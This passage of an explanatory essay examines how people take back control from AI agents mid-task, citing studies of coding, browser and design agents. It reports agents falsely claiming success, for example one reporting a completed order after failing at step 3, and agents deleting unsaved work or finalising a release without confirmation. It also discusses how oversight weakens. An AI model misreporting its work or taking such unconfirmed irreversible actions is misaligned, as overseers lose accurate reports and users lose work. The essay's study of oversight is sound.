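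Anthropic warns that the restoration does not cover files changed by shell commands (text commands to the operating system), most edits by subagents (helpers to which the main agent delegates work), or most changes made outside the session. This is a large gap, since shell commands were more than 45% of the agent actions in *SWE-chat*, although many of them change nothing. Version control, which stores a project's history, can recover many of these files, but it cannot undo actions outside the project, such as sending an email.

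Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic put them at 0.8% of agent actions. If they were spread randomly, a run of 100 actions would still have a 55% chance of including at least one:

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ = 0.55

These actions probably cluster in certain tasks, and many are what the user wanted, such as sending a message. But a person who takes over still needs to know that the message was sent.

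In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in 20,574 programming sessions where a developer objected to something the agent had done. Only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work, and in another, it finalised a release without confirmation. Five of the 11 affected something outside the project. The count of 11 is uncertain because the model's severity ratings matched human experts' ratings in only 64% of a test sample.

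Users can also decline a handback. A programmer can tell an agent what went wrong and let it continue, whereas the captain of the 747 could not have asked the autopilot to try again with the rudder. Of the 1,504 episodes that Tang and colleagues could see resolved, 91.5% ended with the agent fixing the problem after the developer objected, and 5.5% ended with the developer taking over. The true share of takeovers is probably higher, since a developer who corrects the code without telling the agent leaves no trace in the chat.

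### The agent's account of its own work

An AI agent can write a summary of what it did and answer questions about its reasons, which the displays on Air France 447 could not do. This could give an absent user much of the information they missed.

These accounts are sometimes wrong. In 22.6% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found, the agent misreported the state of its work, usually by claiming success too early. For example, it might say that a test or upload had succeeded when the developer's next message showed that it had not.

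The 22.6% is a share of the cases in which a developer objected, not of all agents' reports. The misreports come to about 18 per 100 sessions overall. Baumann and colleagues cite a much lower figure from the research organisation Transluce, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of *SWE-chat* sessions. The definitions probably differ, since Tang and colleagues count any wrong claim about the work, including an honest mistake. Neither figure is likely to include many false claims that nobody could detect from the logs.

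Misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. But the overall rate of episodes fell over the same period, so false reports did not necessarily become more common.

### How control comes back to the user

Agents return control for several reasons, and these affect how well prepared the user is.

Some handbacks are predictable. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists actions that its browser agent may not take under any user settings, including making purchases, trading, creating accounts and permanently deleting files. A user who asks it to order groceries can know in advance that they will have to make the payment themselves, as a driver knows that the car will hand back control at the motorway exit. OpenAI's cloud browser instead asks the user to confirm before a booking or payment, so the user decides whether to proceed but the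 agent continues the task.

OpenAI's agent also prompts the user to take over when it gets stuck. The user can control the remote browser from a phone or computer, and the half-completed page is still open there. (ChatGPT agent, the product that filled the pizza cart, worked in a similar way, but its help page now lists it as discontinued.) The handback is harder for the user when a website blocks automated browsers. OpenAI suggests that users open the page in their own browser, but that browser has none of the agent's cookies or sign-ins, so they may have to start again on that site.

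Agents sometimes need help because they reach a limit on time or text. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), a team of agents translated programs from C to Rust, and users had to step in 29 times, for about five minutes each. Timeouts or text limits caused only three of these interventions, and a restart resolved them. In most of the others, the user corrected the agents, for example by telling them that passing only some of the tests was not enough. The users never edited the code, so these were not full handbacks. Another agent answered routine requests on the user's behalf.

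The most abrupt handback may come when an agent reports that a task is complete but it isn't. As with a silent failure in a car, the user gets no request to take over. They find out only when they check the work, perhaps days later.

Finally, users interrupt agents. In Claude Code they press Escape, and in the cloud browser they ask for a link that gives them control. In about a third of the interruptions in Anthropic's data, users supplied missing context or corrections, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users usually let an agent continue after correcting it, so an interruption often isn't a handback either.

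### Taking over from web agents

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured how people take over from an agent and give the work back. Twenty people each did 20 tasks on real websites, ten set by the researchers and ten they chose themselves. The agent, a browser extension based on GPT-4o, highlighted each action before carrying it out, and the user could pause it or take over at any time.

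The researchers calculated four measures for each person:

- **Frequency** is the number of interventions divided by the total number of steps.
- **Intensity** is the number of human steps divided by the number of agent steps.
- **Position** is how far into the task the human steps come on average, up to 1 for the last step.
- **Return of control** is the share of interventions after which the agent takes at least one more step. Guo and colleagues call this the "handback rate", but there the person hands control back to the agent.

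Suppose a person takes over a ten-step task for steps 5 and 6 and again for step 10. The frequency is 2/10 = 0.2 and the intensity is 3/7 = 0.43. The position is (0.5 + 0.6 + 1.0)/3 = 0.7. The agent resumed after one of the two interventions, so the rate of return is 0.5.

On the set tasks, people took an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps, and their steps took 24 of the 117 seconds. On their own tasks, they took 0.9 of 7.0 steps. These averages are hard to reconcile with the paper's total of 1,476 human steps, which would be 3.7 per task. Based on the set-task averages, each human step took about 15 seconds, but the researchers did not report how much of that time people spent working out what the agent had done.

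People intervened because the agent had made a mistake or was repeating steps without making progress, because it had missed a preference (sometimes one they had never stated), or because it could not handle something on the page, such as a dropdown menu. A statistical method sorted the 20 people into four groups. One group rarely intervened. Another stepped in late and usually finished the task themselves, which is closest to a handback in the sense used here. A third alternated with the agent throughout, and a fourth made short corrections early and then returned control. The groups are plausible, but the researchers chose the number of groups, and 20 people is a small sample to divide into four.

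The study may also understate how often agents need human help, because participants could try each task up to three times and chose which attempt to submit. They were watching the agent, so the study provides little evidence about users who have been away.

Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict when a person would intervene, so that the agent could ask at the right moment. Their best model predicted only 8 of 37 interventions in the test data and raised 8 false alarms. Its accuracy was 85.3%, the same as always predicting no intervention. Even so, 16 people who used an agent with such a predictor rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original participants had rated the older agent. Twelve of the 16 had never used the older agent, so differences between the groups could explain some of the gap.

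### Working at the same time

In the older experiments, either the person or the machine controlled a given task, but in a shared document both can work at once. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, using professional designers and an agent that worked step by step on a shared canvas.

The researchers' first agent could not tell its own changes from the designer's, and it sometimes reversed or misread what the designer had just done. So some of the ten designers stopped intervening while it was running. For a second study, the researchers built CLEO, an agent that tracked who had changed what and adjusted its plan. Twelve designers used it for 255 turns, roughly one every three minutes.

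| What designers did during a turn | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Watched the agent | 70.2% |
| Left it alone and did something else | 69.4% |
| Worked on the design at the same time | 33.7% |
| Gave it new instructions | 26.7% |
| Stopped it | 7.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because designers often did several of these in one turn. They ignored the agent completely in 30% of turns. When they worked alongside it, they might copy an unfinished part for their own use, complete a step it had not reached, or edit an element to show what they wanted.

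These turns had no single moment of handback. A designer who had been editing alongside the agent probably also had a more up-to-date understanding of the work than one who returned after the agent had stopped. But the agent could change the canvas while the designer was thinking. Son and colleagues built CLEO to make this kind of work possible, so the share of such turns, a third, is probably higher than in everyday use.

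### Interruptions and questions in programming

In Anthropic's data, new users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also approved fewer actions individually, so they seem to have switched from checking each step to stepping in when something looked wrong. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

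Baumann and colleagues found the reverse for the same product. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2%. The developers in their study had chosen to publish their sessions and may not be typical. The two teams may also have classified questions differently, and their data come from different months. The move to auto mode may have led to fewer questions, but nobody has tested this.

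Interruptions are a small part of how users supervise these agents. In *SWE-chat*, users corrected the result, rejected it or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. They did so about as often when the agent wrote all the code as when they wrote some themselves.

The typical turn is about as short as the automatic periods in the experiments on cycle length, but when it ends, the user usually reads a result and types a reply instead of taking over the task. Interruption rates therefore do not measure how often handbacks occur, and neither dataset shows how often users finish the work by hand. Interventions of any kind may be getting rarer. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

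## What the findings predict for a half-finished agent task

Users who intervene less often do not necessarily do less work, because each intervention may take more effort. To measure that effort, researchers would have to stop an agent halfway through a task, let its user finish by hand, and compare the result with that of someone who worked by hand throughout. Studies from 2026 cover parts of this comparison, enough to check some of the older research's predictions.

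| Prediction | Condition it needs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reorientation takes longer the more decisions the user did not see | The user did not follow the work | Supported for understanding, untested for time |
| A handback costs more if the agent chose the approach than if it only gathered information | The user has to continue with that approach | Supported for understanding, weakly supported for performance |
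| The first actions after a handback are the most error-prone | The user acts before catching up | Untested |
| Late handbacks are harder to repair than early ones | Later steps build on an earlier error | Mixed results for agents, untested for people |
| Averages over a whole task hide the cost | The cost is brief, or a benefit offsets it | Supported |

### Unseen decisions

Students who missed two minutes of the ship simulation responded more slowly and made more mistakes, although only a few readings had changed. Someone returning to an agent's half-finished task may have missed dozens of decisions, so reorienting will probably take longer.

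*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of ten supervision activities, the most demanding was understanding and reviewing code they had not written, which 59% rated as very or extremely demanding. Tracking changes across files, sessions or agents came next, at 58%. Only 20% logged or audited their agents' actions, so many who took over a half-finished task would probably have to reconstruct the agent's decisions from the files and the chat.

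These are self-reports about supervision in general, not about handbacks. The researchers also discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had completed the survey implausibly fast.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. One wanted to make a change as small as a font size and "ended up spending quite a bit of time understanding the code". Others said that after each correction by the agent they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. The developers rarely watched their agents at work. Many gave them small tasks instead, which limits how many decisions an agent can make before the next review.

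*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a handback experiment. In the study, 54 computer science students had up to 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half used an agent that edited their code directly. The other half used a chatbot that supplied only generic snippets of at most five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

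The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, of which they could see only the snippets in the questions. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add three features, such as a reset button, and everyone could use only the chatbot for help. Few had expected this task.

Students who had used the agent scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. They did worse on three of the four types. The exception was questions about how the game would behave if a piece of code changed, which is arguably what a person continuing the work most needs to know.

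*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar gap in memory among 55 students. Right after handing in their work, 48% of those who had used AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85% of those who had not. In a later test, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. Part of the reason may be that students with AI spent less time working, which on one task was 5.9 minutes compared with 11.4 for students without it.

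Both experiments compare people who made most of the decisions with people who made few. To show that the cost grows with the number of unseen decisions, a study would have to vary that number. Balepur and colleagues have some indirect evidence that it does. Among the students who used the agent, those with shorter programs understood them better. Those who accepted its changes file by file also scored higher on the questions (78%) than those who let changes through by sending the next prompt (62%). But these groups had only seven and six students, and the file-by-file group already knew more about web programming.

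Nobody in these studies timed reorientation separately, so its length in minutes remains unknown.

### Who chose the approach

In the Berlin life-support simulation, only the aid that also carried out the actions led to worse manual control afterwards. An agent that has collected ten articles for a report should therefore be easier to take over from than one that has also chosen the argument and written half the text. This matters only if the user has to continue with the agent's argument, since a user who plans to replace it needs only the articles.

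The programming experiment is a fairly good test of this prediction. The chatbot supplied information, while the agent also decided how to structure the program. But the agent wrote the code too, so its users' lower comprehension could come from not having chosen the design or from not having typed the code. A third group that chose between designs and then let the agent write the code would help separate these explanations.

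There is slight evidence that making the choices helps. Nine of the students who used the agent turned some of the requirements into technical instructions, for example by naming the page element that should display a message. They answered 74% of the questions correctly. The 25 students who at some point copied the requirements into the prompt averaged 65%, though they had about the same background knowledge. The groups overlap because many students used more than one strategy.

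Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured performance instead of understanding. In their largest experiment, people recruited online solved 11 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and some without. The researchers then removed the assistant and gave everyone three more problems. The table groups the 308 people who had the assistant by how they said they used it.

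| Use of the assistant | Last three problems solved | Last three problems skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly for direct answers (189 people) | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification (82) | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all (37) | 89% | 7% |
| Control group without an assistant (277) | 77% | 7% |

People who had asked the assistant only for hints did about as well as the control group, while those who had asked for answers did worse. The groups had performed similarly on an initial test, but people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested in fractions all along. Each of the last three problems was a separate exercise, although one repeated an earlier problem, so nobody had to finish work that the assistant had begun. The loss therefore has more to do with practice and motivation than with losing track of a task.

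In ordinary work, users often intervene because they dislike the agent's approach. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 54% of developers said they intervened because the approach was wrong or overcomplicated. These users have to understand the approach well enough to remove it, which may take longer than continuing with a good one.

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 developers and analysed 102 Reddit discussions. One participant in those discussions still wrote the difficult architectural parts by hand, because this forces a person to understand what the agent is building.

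### The first actions after a handback

Drivers in the Leeds and Iowa simulators steered worst in roughly the first half minute after taking back control, and operators with a poor display were slowest on their first decision. If the same holds when users take over a half-finished task from an agent, they will probably make more mistakes in their first few edits than in later ones.

The prediction holds only if users act before they understand the current state of the task. A driver has to, but someone with a half-written spreadsheet can read it first. The handover might then delay their first edit rather than cause errors in it. An impatient user could still edit before reading and make errors.

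In three experiments, Liu and colleagues measured what people do immediately after losing an assistant. The first two used fractions and the third used reading comprehension.

| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved by control group | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2 (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
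| 3 (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. That experiment excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants could pass that test by asking the AI. The second experiment fixed this with a test at the start, and the gap shrank to six points. The difference in skipping was also no longer statistically significant.

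The experiments show that people did worse at first, but all of them ended after three problems, too early to show whether people would have recovered by the tenth. A loss that disappeared by then would resemble the brief automation deficit, while one that persisted would look more like missed practice, since the control group had solved more of the earlier problems themselves.

A user can also fail by abandoning a half-finished report or sending it back to the agent. The older experiments seldom allowed this kind of failure, because a pilot, for example, cannot skip the landing. A study that counts only errors in the finished work would miss these cases.

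The programming experiment cannot fill the gap because the students answered 12 questions about their code before extending it, which probably reminded them how it worked. A better test would record every edit after a handback and compare how many of the first ten the user later undoes with how many of the next ten.

### Late handbacks

On the 747, the autopilot had masked a growing imbalance for minutes before the captain took over. An agent can similarly make an early mistake and build on it. The later it hands the task back, the more work depends on the mistake. If the agent made no mistake, a late handback should be easier than an early one, because less work remains.

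*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse, keyboard and command line. In one case, a user asks for his usual order from the restaurant chain Sweetgreen. The agent, Kimi-K3, fails to open his order history at step 3, carries on, and falsely reports success at step 43.

The researchers collected 619 such failures from six agents and found the first harmful error in each. They then recreated the state of the computer at up to six moments, from immediately after the error to 25 steps later. An agent then took over with the history of the work but no warning that anything was wrong. The table shows how often three of the agents, starting from their own failures, completed the task in at least one of three attempts. The number of starting points in the table covers all six agents.

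| Steps since the error | Starting points | GPT 5.5 | Kimi-K3 | EvoCUA-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 602 | 20.1% | 11.6% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 443 | 24.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 373 | 20.9% | 7.4% | 4.4% |
| 15 | 328 | 20.1% | 11.8% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 273 | 25.5% | 23.1% | 4.6% |
| 25 | 231 | 18.9% | 9.1% | 2.3% |

EvoCUA-32B, a weaker agent, mostly did worse the later it took over. GPT 5.5 and Kimi-K3 did not show this pattern up to 20 steps, where both had their best results. All three did worse at 25 steps than at 20. Hu and colleagues point out that the agents could see only the 20 most recent screenshots, so at 25 steps the error was out of view and they had to infer it from its effects.

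This explanation is plausible, but the rows also contain different tasks. A run that ended ten steps after its error has no starting point at 25 steps, so the later rows include only runs that continued longer after the error. Isolating the effect of delay would require comparing the same failed runs at every depth.

Errors first became evident a median of 17 steps after they happened, and 60% of those that became evident did so only at the very last step. Agents that recognised a problem still succeeded in only 15.6% of runs, compared with 12.2% for those that did not. (Both rates are higher than most in the table, so they probably rest on a different measure of success.) Agents often identified the error but left the damaged file or record as it was, or repaired only some of the consequences.

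People might do better or worse than the agent. The man who wanted his usual order would recognise the wrong salad immediately, whereas the agent had to look it up. But he would not see the history of 43 steps unless he looked for it, and would not know which other orders or records the agent had touched.

### What averages hide

In the Navy research on adaptive automation, a ten-minute average would have hidden a brief loss after a handback. An average can also hide a lasting loss if something else offsets it, as seems to have happened in the programming experiment.

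When the students added the three features without the agent, the two groups did about equally well because two effects roughly cancelled out. The students who had used the agent started with code that completed more of the first task correctly, but they understood that code less. When Balepur and colleagues compared students whose first versions had been equally good, those who had used the agent did worse at extending them.

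This adjustment is less reliable than the direct comparison because the study randomized the tools but not the quality of the first version. A student who got a poor result with a capable agent may differ in other ways from one who got an equally poor result with a chatbot.

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) measured programmers' mental load by having them respond to a separate signal while they read code with or without AI help. Slower responses indicate a heavier load. The programmers responded 11.2% more slowly with AI, and were still slower during a quiz after the researchers took the AI away. Their quiz scores were almost identical, at 3.22 and 3.23 out of 4, so the scores alone would not have shown the difference in load.

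But equal or better average performance with AI does not always hide a decline once the AI is removed. In the randomised experiment reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people worked on a business problem and then answered questions about it and its cause without AI. Those who had used AI during the task did no worse, and people with less education did modestly better. They may have learned from the assistant, as students can from a tutor. So removing AI does not always harm performance, though answering questions about a finished analysis is easier than completing one that someone else started.

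The survey of developers by Wu and colleagues had similarly mixed results. In it, 83% of respondents said agents had reduced their workload. Half of all respondents said this and also found at least five of the ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Their work may have become lighter overall but harder in places.

### When delegation saves time

A simple calculation shows how a large cost can go unnoticed. Suppose that a task takes M minutes by hand. Delegating it takes D minutes to brief the agent and check the result. With probability p, the agent hands the task back unfinished, and the user needs R minutes to reorient and F minutes to repair and finish it. On average, delegation saves the user time if

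D + p(R + F) < M

Take a task that needs 60 minutes by hand, with D = 10, R = 20 and F = 45 (the numbers are invented). Delegation then pays as long as

p < (60 − 10) / (20 + 45) = 50/65 = 77%

If reorientation takes twice as long, the limit falls to 50/85, or 59%, which is still high. At a handback probability of 30%, the user spends an average of 10 + 0.3 × 65 = 29.5 minutes per task, or 35.5 minutes if reorientation time doubles. Both are far below 60 minutes.

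Seven out of ten tasks take 10 minutes. The other three take 75 minutes each, or 95 if the reorientation time R doubles, and for each of those three the user would have been better off without the agent. Someone who tracks only the weekly total would barely notice that R had doubled.

The user in this example should start again by hand, because that takes 60 minutes and reorienting and repairing takes 65. With a fresh start after each handback, the limit rises to 50/60, or 83%, and R no longer matters. But the user has to decide this straight away, because someone who spends 20 minutes reading the agent's work before giving up on it will spend 90 minutes in total.

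A fresh start can also mean restarting the agent. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that correcting an agent that had gone off course often failed, so they stopped it, rewrote the prompt and began again. Starting over also worked better than continuing from a weaker model's work in the handoff experiments with Claude models.

Checking is the hardest part to quantify. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said that agents often claimed to be finished when parts were missing or broken. This is a share of developers, so it cannot be used as p. A user who misses such a failure may discover it weeks later, when R and F have both grown. Spending another ten minutes checking every task would lower the limit from 77% to 40/65, or 62%, but might well be worth it.

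Developers already make a rough version of this calculation. In the same survey, 38% said they worked without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than the task itself. Their estimates may be poor, though. Wu and colleagues cite an early 2025 experiment in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. Today's agents are much better, so the 19% figure is out of date, but people may still misjudge how long their own part of the work takes.

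### Will people still need to take over?

The calculation treats R as fixed, but R will grow if "oversight degrades the overseer", as Mitchell and colleagues put it in their position paper.

They also describe how training could make this worse:

1. A tired user approves plans that sound confident, without checking them.
2. The developer of the agent treats the approvals as a sign of good work and trains the next version on them.
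3. The next version produces plans that are even easier to approve, and users check still less.

Mitchell and colleagues propose many countermeasures. Users could write down their own view before they see the agent's, or regularly do some of the work without AI. Employers could rotate people between tasks and plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Planting errors has some support from the Berlin simulation, where students who had seen the aid fail once rarely accepted a later wrong diagnosis.

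Knowing about failures may not be enough to make people review an agent's actions closely. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers and found that 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after they controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives little reason to expect that warnings alone would make people more careful, though it doesn't show that knowing about problems causes them to review less.

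Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but point out that a tired user may not read them. The third is that well-aligned agents will not need oversight. They reply that nobody has yet shown that this is achievable. They do not test their feedback loop or their remedies as a whole, so the long-term decline they describe is still mostly a prediction.

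Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, starts from a similar observation but draws the opposite conclusion. Human reviewers tend to approve an agent's code because it looks right and passes the tests, and they cannot read as fast as agents write. Monperrus therefore calls mandatory human review of such code a dead end. He proposes that a second, independent agent review it, and that a person step in only when that agent is uncertain or the change is risky.

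The survey supports the premise. Sixty-nine percent of the developers agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with the code that agents produce, and half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Whether agents are ready to replace these reviewers is a separate question, on which Monperrus relies mainly on their rapid progress on programming benchmarks and presents no new experiment. He acknowledges that a model may approve a change it has not understood, and that it may miss the same kinds of errors as the model that wrote the change. He suggests using several different models and training them to report uncertainty.

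Another agent could also take over the unfinished task. Hu and colleagues trained a small model on 8,577 examples of successful recovery and had it continue from Kimi-K3's failures. When it took over immediately after the error, it completed 16.6% of the tasks, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3, which is far stronger on ordinary tasks. When it took over 15 or more steps after the error, it no longer did better than Kimi-K3. A specialist can apparently rescue some failed work, but both models left most of these tasks unfinished.

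Some developers already work this way. One developer in the Reddit discussions that Park and colleagues studied had other agents watch for a stuck agent and help it. In the 30 discussions they coded first, the researchers marked 127 passages about telling an agent what to correct and only 40 about fixing the work by hand. The developers they observed took over mainly when a change was simple or quicker to make themselves. These handbacks take the least effort, so people may be avoiding the harder ones by sending the work back to the agent.

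Some handoffs to a person are unavoidable, because another agent may be no more able than the first to supply a missing password, decide what the user wants, or accept legal responsibility for a change. Monperrus would also keep people in charge of high-risk changes and unfamiliar designs, which are probably the hardest to take over after months of letting agents do the routine work.

Rare handbacks could still be a good bargain. In the example above, a handback probability of 30% costs an average of 0.3 × 65 = 19.5 minutes per task. If better agents reduce the probability to 10%, R could rise from 20 minutes to 150 before the average cost was as high again:

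0.1 × (150 + 45) = 19.5 minutes

Mitchell and colleagues and Monperrus could both be right: each handback could become much harder while people spend less time on handbacks overall. The overall saving doesn't help if the user does not have 150 minutes, for example because a website is down, or no longer has the skill to finish the task.
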